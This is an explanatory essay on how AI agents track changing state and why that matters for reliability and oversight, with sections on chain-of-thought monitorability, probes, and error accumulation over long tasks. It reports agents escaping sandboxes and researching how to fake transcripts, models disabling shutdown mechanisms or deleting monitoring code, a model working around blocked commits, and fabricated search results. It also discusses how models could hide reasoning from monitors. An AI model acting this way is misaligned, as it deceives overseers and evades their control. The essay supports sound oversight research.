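# Why internal state tracking matters for the reliability and oversight of AI agents

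## What an agent's state is and where it can be held

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can act as well as answer. The model writes a command, the program executes it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Agents edit code, search files and run tests, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and most steps depend on facts that have changed since earlier steps. For example, a file may have moved, a test that failed may now pass, or the customer may have withdrawn an instruction. Internal state tracking means keeping up with these changes inside the model, without writing the result down. Reliability depends on it, since an agent that is wrong about its situation will tend to act wrongly. It also matters for oversight, because people supervise agents mostly by reading what the agents write.

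*Environment state* is what is true in the world the agent acts on, such as file contents, locks or positions. *Task state* is what the agent has done, what remains to be done and which constraints hold. A *belief* is the agent's estimate of either state. Using the word does not imply that the agent is conscious. Researchers measure beliefs by asking the model directly, watching its behaviour or training a small classifier on its internals. *State tracking* means keeping a belief correct as events change the state.

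### Three files and four announcements

Suppose an agent looks after three files, alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log. Its instructions are to move every unlocked file to an archive and never to touch a locked one. The first message in its prompt states whether each file is locked. After that, a background job occasionally toggles a lock, and the agent sees an announcement that names the file but not its new lock state. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) uses a slightly more complex version of this setup to test language-model agents. The left-hand column below shows everything the prompt contains about the locks after four announcements.

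| Text in the prompt | alpha.log | beta.log | gamma.log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening list: alpha unlocked, beta locked, gamma unlocked | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| Job toggled the lock on beta.log | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| Job toggled the lock on gamma.log | unlocked | unlocked | locked |
| Job toggled the lock on beta.log | unlocked | locked | locked |
| Job toggled the lock on beta.log | unlocked | unlocked | locked |

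The history determines the bottom row. With 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked, a file's current lock is its opening value plus the number of toggles, modulo 2. For beta.log that gives (1 + 3) mod 2 = 0, so the file is unlocked. A ten-line script could replay the announcements and compute every lock correctly. No line of the prompt contains the answer, though. The opening list has the only explicit statements about beta.log and gamma.log, and both are now false.

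Any one of these announcements is easy to understand. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to combining them, because the state after each event depends on every event before it. If the agent misses a toggle, its count for that file stays wrong until it checks the lock or misses another toggle, and in Mouseli and Moayedi's test a check uses up one of at most eight turns. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) study a more general form of the problem, working out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. They chose it because many other tasks reduce to it. A lock is about the smallest case, with only two values to swap.

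The bottom row is environment state. For the task state, suppose the agent archived alpha.log early on. Then alpha.log is done, beta.log remains and can be moved, and gamma.log has to wait because it is locked. If the agent tries to move gamma.log anyway, the command fits two explanations equally well: the agent thought the file was unlocked, or it knew about the lock and ignored the rule. An overseer would want to know whether the agent made a factual mistake or disobeyed its instructions.

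### How a transformer agent runs

Nearly all frontier models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,560 numbers per token and passes them through 34 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step updates each token's list separately. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. The model uses the last token's numbers from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

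Information in this process moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, never back down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, draw out the consequence: whatever a model works out in a late layer can reach the early layers again only by way of a token that the model has written. The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, its *chain of thought*, therefore serves as working memory on long problems. (How far a model can get in a fixed number of layers, before it needs that memory, has a theory of its own.)

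An agent wraps a second loop around this one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program, or harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools, details such as the current directory, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. Codex also sends the whole conversation with every request, so OpenAI's server doesn't need to store anything from the previous step. A growing text carries the agent from one step to the next. When the text passes a set length, the harness replaces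 it with a shorter substitute, which is called compaction.

### Three places for the state, and who can inspect them

The answer for beta.log could sit in the activations, in the reasoning text or in a written state record.

If the model works out the lock in its activations, it acts without writing anything. Inspecting activations requires running the model or getting the numbers from whoever does. Developers can inspect their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can inspect a model whose weights are public, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet cannot. Even with full access, someone inspecting Gemma 3 4B has to interpret 2,560 unlabelled numbers per token at each of 34 layers.

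Anyone who reads English can check state that a model records in its reasoning text, but not everyone has access to that text. For example, a model might write that the job has toggled beta.log three times since the opening list, so the file must now be unlocked. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, says they can get a summary at most. A separate model writes the summary, the newest models omit it by default, and no setting returns the raw text. The full reasoning travels with the conversation in encrypted form, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* confirms that someone inspecting a transcript can't read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise says that outside developers can't see reasoning tokens, although the tokens take up room in the prompt. Anyone who runs gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, gets the raw text. A monitor at the company that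 developed the model may therefore be able to read reasoning that a customer's monitor can't, even when both are watching the same agent, so claims about what "a monitor" can see need to specify whose monitor it is.

Reasoning text can also be short-lived. Under the rules in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it stays in the prompt while the model is calling tools and is removed after the model gives a final answer. The chat templates of the Qwen models in Mouseli and Moayedi's test remove earlier reasoning by default. Text from earlier turns that stays in the prompt is called *retained notes*, and each note records the situation at the time the model wrote it.

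A *written state record* is a file or structured memory in which the agent system keeps the current state. It might include a line listing beta.log as unlocked, which the agent overwrites after each announcement. Codex has a tool for updating a task plan. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) gave the agents in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* a private memory divided into goals and plans, salient facts, and active inferences; the agent system updates it every turn and puts it back into the prompt. Whoever administers the system can open a record like that, which is much of its appeal for oversight. But an agent system can also store things that its operator cannot read. When Codex compacts a conversation, OpenAI's server returns an encrypted item that Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of what came before.

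### Two meanings of "held only in activations"

People who worry about state that exists "only in the activations" can have two quite different situations in mind.

In the milder case, a fact follows from the visible text but is not stated there. The lock on gamma.log is an example. The transcript contains all the information a monitor needs to work out that the file is locked, whether or not the agent ever mentions it. The monitor has to replay the announcements, which takes effort and, over a thousand events, a careful program.

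In the more serious case, a reader cannot practically recover the fact from the text. The lock example also includes such a fact. If the agent mistakenly believes that gamma.log is unlocked and has written nothing about it, a reader can replay the transcript and work out that the file is locked, but cannot tell that the agent believes otherwise. An overseer often wants to know what the agent believes.

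A guessing game illustrates the second situation. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) asked ChatGPT's voice mode to choose a secret five-digit number and score guesses against it. In each of five games, the assistant claimed to have a number but contradicted its own answers, first doing so between turns 4 and 7. They conclude that no number existed. The model's stored activations are a deterministic function of the text and the weights, and chance enters only through the output tokens, so a choice that the model never wrote down is not recorded anywhere. Baldelli and colleagues prove a similar result. If the public conversation fits two secret words equally well, an agent that sees only the conversation must reply in the same way whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be right in both cases.

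Both arguments assume that nothing settles which of two possible secrets is the real one, so they do not cover a secret that the weights determine. A model whose weights led it, given this exact prompt, to compute 49152 afresh at every turn would host the game without error. The number would appear nowhere in the transcript, and a person reading the chat could not find it until the guesses had narrowed it down. Current chat models evidently do not do this, since the standard ones that Baldelli and colleagues tested failed at every size. Still, it is the clearest example of the more serious meaning, which is information that the text and weights together determine but that no reader can get from the text alone.

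This determinism is well supported. To save time, servers store some of the activations for past tokens, the keys and values used in the attention step. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, discarded this store on six open models and recomputed everything at each step. When the program always chose the most probable token, the models produced exactly the same 30 tokens as before. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters, but the argument depends on the architecture, not on size. An exact match does require the arithmetic to run in the same order. In layers that use only a limited window of past tokens, rebuilding the keys also requires the token's position within the window. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, worked in the opposite direction and reconstructed the exact input text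 from a model's activations. In billions of comparisons, they found no two inputs with the same activations.

Given the weights, text and activations each determine the other. In a strict information-theoretic sense, a monitor with the text therefore has nearly everything, but that is of little use in practice. A 600-digit number similarly determines its prime factors, but nobody can read them off the digits. Recomputing the activations returns the same unlabelled numbers that the model had, with no indication of which combination of them represents "gamma.log is unlocked". For a closed model, outsiders can't even recompute the activations, because they lack both the weights and the full reasoning text.

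For some designs, the visible transcript guarantees even less. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) considers models that feed their final activations directly back in as the next input, without producing a word in between, and models that store activations in a persistent memory. Such a memory can carry over from earlier sessions, in which case the current transcript no longer determines what the model computes. Korbak and colleagues allow that even a model writing ordinary text might come to use words with meanings that readers cannot decode, though they think current models mostly use words as people do.

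For oversight, the two meanings call for different remedies. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates cases where the chain of thought omits the relevant information or states it illegibly from cases where the information is plain and the monitor still gets it wrong. If a monitor has every announcement and still misjudges gamma.log, a better monitor would fix the error. But if the agent never wrote down its own belief, reading the same text more carefully helps little, and someone has to get the agent to write more or look inside the model.

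Researchers usually look for state inside a model with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's activations, using examples where the answer is known. As Andreas explained in *Language Models as World Models* (2024), the probe has to be very simple, or it may learn to track the state by itself and prove nothing about the model. The best-known early evidence that models hold such a state comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on sequences of moves, without ever showing it a board. Their probes recovered the position of the pieces from its activations with high accuracy, and when they altered the activations to match a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Linear probes, the simplest kind, did poorly at first. In *Emergent Linear Representations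 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that this was because the first team had labelled the squares black, white or empty, while the model encoded them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes worked once the labels matched the model's encoding.

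## The main views on why state tracking matters

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server, a job of several hundred steps. Early on, the agent makes a copy called customers_tmp, which it plans to delete at the end. Halfway through, an engineer points the company's website at that copy, and the change appears in one line of the agent's tool output. When the migration ends, the agent deletes customers_tmp as planned, which takes the website down.

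Researchers have at least three explanations for failures like this. They also disagree about how much it hinders an overseer if the agent never wrote down what it thought customers_tmp was.

### Why long tasks fail

On the *lost-state view*, the agent lost track of the true state and then acted sensibly on a false belief about it. Deleting a temporary copy after a migration is good practice. The agent went wrong earlier, when the copy stopped being temporary and the agent did not update its belief.

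Decision theory gives this view a precise argument. Theorists describe an agent that cannot see its whole environment as facing a *partially observable Markov decision process*. At step t, its belief state assigns a probability to every possible state s of the environment, given all its observations o and actions a so far:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) explains that an optimal agent needs nothing from its past except its belief about the current state, and introduces a system built on this idea. The first 300 steps can affect step 301 only through that belief, so an agent whose belief is false can reason flawlessly and still delete the website's data. The theorem shows that a correct belief would be enough for an agent that always chooses well, but real agents may choose badly even when their beliefs are correct.

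The lost-state view also implies that a longer prompt won't solve the problem. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes the next barrier for long-running agents as "maintaining an actionable representation of the current world", which takes more than keeping the history. In the database example, the line about the website is still in the prompt at the end, but the agent has to connect it to a plan it made a hundred steps before.

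Errors of this kind are hard for the agent to notice. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), an agent that commits early to a false assumption reuses it and takes later results as confirmation, so its beliefs stay consistent with each other while drifting from the real environment. The agent would take every successful query to customers_tmp as a sign that the temporary copy was healthy. The paper's own examples are beliefs that were false from the start, such as the belief that a programming interface has a function that doesn't exist. Better record-keeping helps with facts that change, but an agent that starts with a false premise will record it as fact.

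People who hold the *accumulation view* think this overemphasizes one kind of error. An agent can also misread an error message, mistype a path, pick the wrong tool or stop too soon. Each of these mistakes may be rare, but an agent that takes several hundred steps has several hundred chances to make one, and a single uncorrected mistake is enough to fail many tasks. On this view, long tasks fail more often because they have more steps at which something can go wrong.

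The errors may not be independent. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes how early mistakes spread through a long run, leaving agents stuck repeating an attempt or committed to something hard to reverse. If the agent gives a column the wrong data type at step 12, it can spoil records at every later step even if it knows exactly where it is in the migration, so lasting damage doesn't prove that the agent lost track of its state.

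On this view, the sensible course is to lower the error rate everywhere, get better at catching errors, and give state tracking attention in proportion to the share of errors it accounts for. That share could still be large. Although the same paper focuses on accumulating errors, the system it proposes, BeliefWeaver, improves state tracking. It keeps a record of what the agent has explored, and the record survives when the agent backs up to try another route.

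On the *unused-information view*, the agent knew the relevant fact but did not act on it. It would have correctly named the database the website was using if asked just before the deletion. It deleted customers_tmp anyway because the clean-up was in its plan.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating why models misbehave, describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to write a prompt that would make another model better at mathematics in general. Kimi often included in the prompt the sample problems it had for checking its work. It stopped when the harness required it to write down, after each turn, whether it risked doing this. This requirement added no new information about the task. The investigators attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement.

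The same post suggests that models may be "split-brained", an idea drawn mostly from Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. This could explain how a model can know something and fail to use it. A model might hold a belief at one token and not at another, or one circuit might drive an action while a different circuit represents disapproval of it. We generally assume that a person who knows a database is live still knows it while typing the delete command, but for a model this has to be established separately.

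If this view is right, more accurate tracking will achieve little by itself, and developers should work on getting the agent to use the state it has tracked when it chooses an action. *Beyond Memory* describes a similar problem, *Belief Trapping*, in which an agent with a consistent belief keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. Its system checks for this separately from the belief itself. *Agent-BRACE* goes further by using one model to write out the belief, including how confident it is, and another to choose the action. A developer can then see whether the belief or the choice was at fault, which is much harder when one model does both.

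### Why a monitor needs beliefs as well as actions

The log of commands fits all three explanations, as well as a worse one, that the agent deleted customers_tmp knowing that the website ran on it and that the company would object.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses *misalignment* for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and *mistake* for cases where it did not know that its outputs would cause the harm. Its example of a mistake is a failure to know the state of a power grid. The agent running the grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

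Shah and colleagues separate mistakes from misalignment because the remedies differ. For mistakes, they recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, more capable systems, gradual deployment and checks that an action is safe before it runs. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it closely.

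Applying the wrong remedy can have serious consequences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should prevent a repeat. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way around the filter. In the database case, it might empty the tables one by one with commands the filter does not recognise.

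The opposite error is to assume that every confused model is hostile, which wastes resources and makes people slower to believe later warnings. The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They stopped disabling it once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

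Some evaluations already grade agents by what they believed. In one test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI can use an override code that prevents a person's rescue. The grading rule counts this as harmful only if the AI understood what the code would do. An AI that thought the code would confirm the emergency call is not at fault, even though the person still dies. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that operate computers. It uses the chain of thought to separate harms the agent planned from harms caused by limited ability, because only the second kind would go away as models improve.

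Without such evidence, an investigator has to rely on a default assumption. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents, considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing its own aim, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. The study instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when the cause is unclear. That seems reasonable for error-prone models, but as the study acknowledges, error becomes a less plausible explanation for some behaviours as models improve.

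Even a perfect record of an agent's beliefs would not always show whether a failure was a mistake or misalignment. The same investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic type check to a software library and commit the change. Errors already in the library blocked the commit, and the model sometimes found a workaround instead of fixing them. When the investigators described the situation as someone else's, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone, so a mistaken belief about what to do was unlikely to explain its behavior. But it also didn't try to hide the workaround when it had the chance. They concluded that the model was in some real sense lazy and that there was no substantial evidence it was misaligned, but said they could easily be wrong. An agent that knows a fact but fails to use it doesn't fit clearly into either category. Shah and colleagues avoid some of this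 difficulty by using "know" very broadly, so that it covers even an instinctive bias that a model picked up in training.

Using belief as the test of honesty also carries a risk. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses a definition from Evans and colleagues under which an AI is honest if it believes what it states. A system that gains from a falsehood then has an incentive to believe it, a problem known as *strategic delusion*. Overseers who forgive mistakes could create the same incentive, because an agent would benefit from convenient mistakes. *Honesty and Its Limits* answers that such a delusion is part of a larger dishonest act, but a monitor would have to examine much more than the single belief to detect that act.

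Some experts doubt that preventing harm requires internal state tracking. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its work by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a disagreement over whether it is enough to monitor agents' actions and block or undo suspicious ones. A rule against deleting any live database without a person's approval would have saved the website regardless of what the agent was thinking. That is a good argument for the rule, but the program enforcing it must also track which database is live. After an incident, the company still has to decide whether to keep using the model, which depends on why the model acted as it did.

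### What happens to oversight when the state stays out of the text

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the same institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, is the main statement of the worry. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. It concludes that oversight depends on properties that today's AI systems happen to have and may well lose. For example, models often reason in readable text, and agents store their memories and exchange messages in text. Later systems might store memories as lists of numbers or keep changing their weights between sessions.

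The main concern is that monitoring has no adequate substitute for the chain of thought. According to Taylor's summary of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the chain of thought is currently the most informative signal for monitoring. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when harmful actions are obvious, while methods for reading a model's internals are promising but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in the same work that many of the properties oversight depends on had begun to weaken, some faster than they had expected.

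In the database example, the agent might write that it no longer needs the temporary copy. A monitor could compare that sentence with the earlier line about the website and prevent the deletion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that reasoning text can expose flawed reasoning as well as harmful intent before the agent acts. If the agent writes nothing, the monitor sees only a routine clean-up command. Korbak and colleagues warn that even a harmless-looking chain of thought provides little reassurance if the model can do the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations.

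Investigators also need text to find out what to ask. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits this argument mostly to Rohin Shah. Even if a chain of thought let a monitor correctly answer any yes-or-no question about the agent, someone would still have to think of the right question. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results to replace planted, defamatory ones about the company. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had mistaken the planted material for a kind of attack on itself that it had been trained to ignore. Few people would have thought to test for that without a lead. In the method described in *Model Incrimination*, researchers read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then test these by changing the agent's environment.

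Korbak and colleagues share the worry, but they also supply the main argument that the text will stay informative. They argue that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out of the company unnoticed, probably require long planning, for which a transformer needs its chain of thought as working memory. So on a hard enough task, the model has to write down information it is using, and because models learn to write from human text, people can by default understand it. They call this combination the *externalized reasoning property*.

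The argument applies to state tracking when the tracking is hard. If customers_tmp had been renamed or redirected hundreds of times, the agent might have to reason in writing to work out its status, and a monitor could read that reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues call this the *necessity* to think out loud, meaning that the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning. They distinguish it from a *propensity* to think out loud even on tasks the model could do silently. The same sentence in a transcript can come from either, but an overseer can rely more on reasoning the model needs. A model may drop steps it writes only out of habit if training rewards short reasoning, or omit them on purpose if it realises someone is reading. It cannot omit the steps it needs and still do the task, although it might learn to disguise them.

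Monitoring that depends on propensity still catches misbehaviour that would otherwise go unseen, and Korbak and colleagues think it is worth having. They do not know how much of chain-of-thought monitoring's success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. This matters for forecasting because a monitor that does well on today's models may depend on a tendency that later models lack.

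The necessity argument covers only beliefs that are hard to compute. This is a particular problem for state tracking, because the belief that separates a mistake from misalignment may be easy to compute. An agent can infer from a line of tool output that customers_tmp is now live. It doesn't need to write down such a short inference, even though an investigator may later want a record of it. Korbak and colleagues concede much of this. They note that the visible reasoning on a hard task may be only the harmless part, and that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with higher stakes. For example, an agent can delete a database with one command. The necessity argument also assumes that frontier models will keep reasoning in text, but the experts UK AISI interviewed disagree about whether designs that reason in hidden internal states will take over.

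The remaining view is that overseers can do without some of the text because they can read activations directly. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) bases this argument on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators worked mainly from transcripts, which the agents had researched how to fake or delete. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations. Henry concludes that the model "looked unreadable because it went unread". A model that behaves well only when watched can pass a behavioural test, but Henry sees no obvious way for the same trick to fool someone who reads the model's computation.

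Henry wants to add a source of evidence and keep monitoring the text. OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Probes are already in use, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

To make up for missing text, though, activations would have to reveal particular beliefs, such as whether the agent thought customers_tmp was a temporary copy, and not just that something is wrong. Henry acknowledges that the tools are young and quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most of them struggle with large models acting over long tasks. Shah's point about questions applies here too, because a researcher has to choose a fact before training a probe to detect it.

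### Five questions that divide the views

1. Do agents lose track before they act wrongly? The lost-state view predicts a false belief before the first wrong action, and better performance once someone corrects it. On the unused-information view, the agent's belief is correct when it goes wrong. If errors of every kind accumulate, false beliefs should be one cause among several.

2. Does written reasoning store the state or work it out? If a model has to compute the state in text, it cannot skip the text on a hard problem, and the necessity argument holds. If it computes the state in its activations and uses text only as a reminder, it could leave the reminder out whenever it can do without one.

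3. Does keeping the state in a written record help? It should if agents fail because they lose the state. An agent that does not act on what it knows may not act on the record either, and a monitor that trusted the record would then be misled about what was driving the agent.

4. How much can a model track without writing? The more it can track, the fewer tasks the necessity argument covers, and the more a monitor depends on the model's habit of thinking out loud.

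5. Can a monitor read the state from activations? If so, a developer could recover some beliefs that its model never wrote down. Otherwise, the concern in *Loss of Oversight* applies in full to every belief that stays out of the text.

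## How errors accumulate over a long task

The accumulation view rests on a short calculation. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, mistakes at different steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 completes a 40-step task 67% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 500-step task, such as a database migration, 0.7% of the time.

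Small improvements in per-step accuracy, p, have large effects, though. The chance of completing a task falls to 50% at a length of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would look small on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can hide progress on long ones.

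The pessimistic reading is better known. In March 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. LeCun applied the formula to tokens, arguing that if each token has a chance e of being wrong, all n tokens are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which goes to zero as the text gets longer.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens hardly matter. They cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, such as factual claims and references to something earlier. Grammar and the surrounding words largely settle the others. With k of these key tokens among n, their formula is

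P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole answer is right about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 of the tokens carry that risk and each of the others goes wrong once in 100,000 times, the answer is right 40% of the time.

That is a big difference, but the decay is still exponential as long as key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. At 10,000 tokens, with 900 of them key, the same error rates give about 0.01%. The decay is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, and that it may even level off, but they say nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They leave the steps of agents to future work. The reply seems weaker for agents, since most commands in a migration involve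 some decision, and a longer migration has more decisions.

### A half-life for agents

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines an agent's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% reliability for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR now finds it doubling about every 3.6 months.

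A company that hands an agent a live database wants much better odds of success than 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate how long a task can be at other success rates. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the agent fails in the next minute of the task, given that it has not failed yet, with minutes again counted in human time. If this rate is constant, the chance of success falls with the number of minutes just as pⁿ falls with the number of steps, and agents have a half-life, as radioactive atoms do. An agent with a 27-hour half-life completes a 27-hour task half the time and a 54-hour task a quarter of the time.

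Under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a 90% success rate, the multiplier is 0.152, so a 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 4 hours. For 99%, the multiplier is 0.0145, and the same horizon shrinks to just under 24 minutes.

A constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length, fit METR's early data on agents well. Ord took this as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In the same data, people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. Ord thought people might be better at repairing failed subtasks, though a mix of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

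### Later data on the hazard rate

The high-reliability figures have not matched measurements well. METR's original paper on horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the hypothesis. What persuaded Ord was another analyst's fit of the METR data to a Weibull curve, which has one extra parameter:

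S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, s sets the overall scale, and k is now a shape parameter. When k is 1, the hazard is constant, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. In the data, k was below 1 for every AI agent, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon, assuming k = 0.6 still holds for the newest models.

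| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% horizon | 23.5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Success on a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 108-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The 99% horizon is very uncertain, so the 84-second figure is not a sound basis for planning. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about twenty times further out. The constant-hazard model remains a fair rough guide for tasks near the 50% horizon, but it is probably too optimistic for short tasks that have to succeed.

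The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between human workers would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting this one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, though the doubling time would barely change. Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Horizons on benchmark tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, and finds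 the extrapolations 33 and 41 times longer.

A more basic problem with reading the Weibull result as a fact about how agents behave is that METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 5%. Average success is 79% at 10 steps, 46% at 100 and 41% at 200. The risk per step appears to fall as the agent works, but it is constant within each task. By 100 steps the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the successes are easy ones.

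Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the curve alone cannot rule it out, because a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these cases because they show how much the tasks differ from one another. Zhao reports that an anonymous team used such runs to correct METR's data and found values of k above 1, which means the hazard rises. The correction assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length.

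Zhao tested whether the hazard, the chance of an error at each step, stays constant. The open model Qwen3-8B had to compute a chain of numbers, multiplying each result by one number from a list and adding another to get the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version with identical first halves, and the model attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. It did even worse on the second half. If the hazard were constant, the success rate over 48 steps would be the square of the rate over the first 24, but the measured rate was about 50 percentage points below that.

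The hazard clearly rose on this task. Zhao separated the possible causes in a later experiment. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the loss of accuracy in the first 24 steps, and asking for more steps made little difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same loss on chains of 48 and 96 steps, and the longer lists caused about half of it. Accuracy also fell on a version of the task in which no step used the previous result, so a longer input lowers accuracy even when there is no state to carry forward.

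*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) gives the simple formula more support. Across 10,664 runs, a constant error rate per step fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, accuracy stayed high up to a critical length and then collapsed. However, the comparison included only two alternatives, a sudden threshold and a straight line, so a slowly rising error rate could easily have been classified as constant.

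### When the error is a false belief

Agents correct many of their mistakes in a migration quickly. If the agent mistypes a path, the command fails, the error message appears in the next prompt and the agent corrects it. A false belief can last much longer because it need not cause an error message. An agent that still believes customers_tmp is a temporary copy can run two hundred more commands without an error, and any that depend on what customers_tmp is will be wrong. In the formula pⁿ, each mistake counts as one failed step, however long its effects last.

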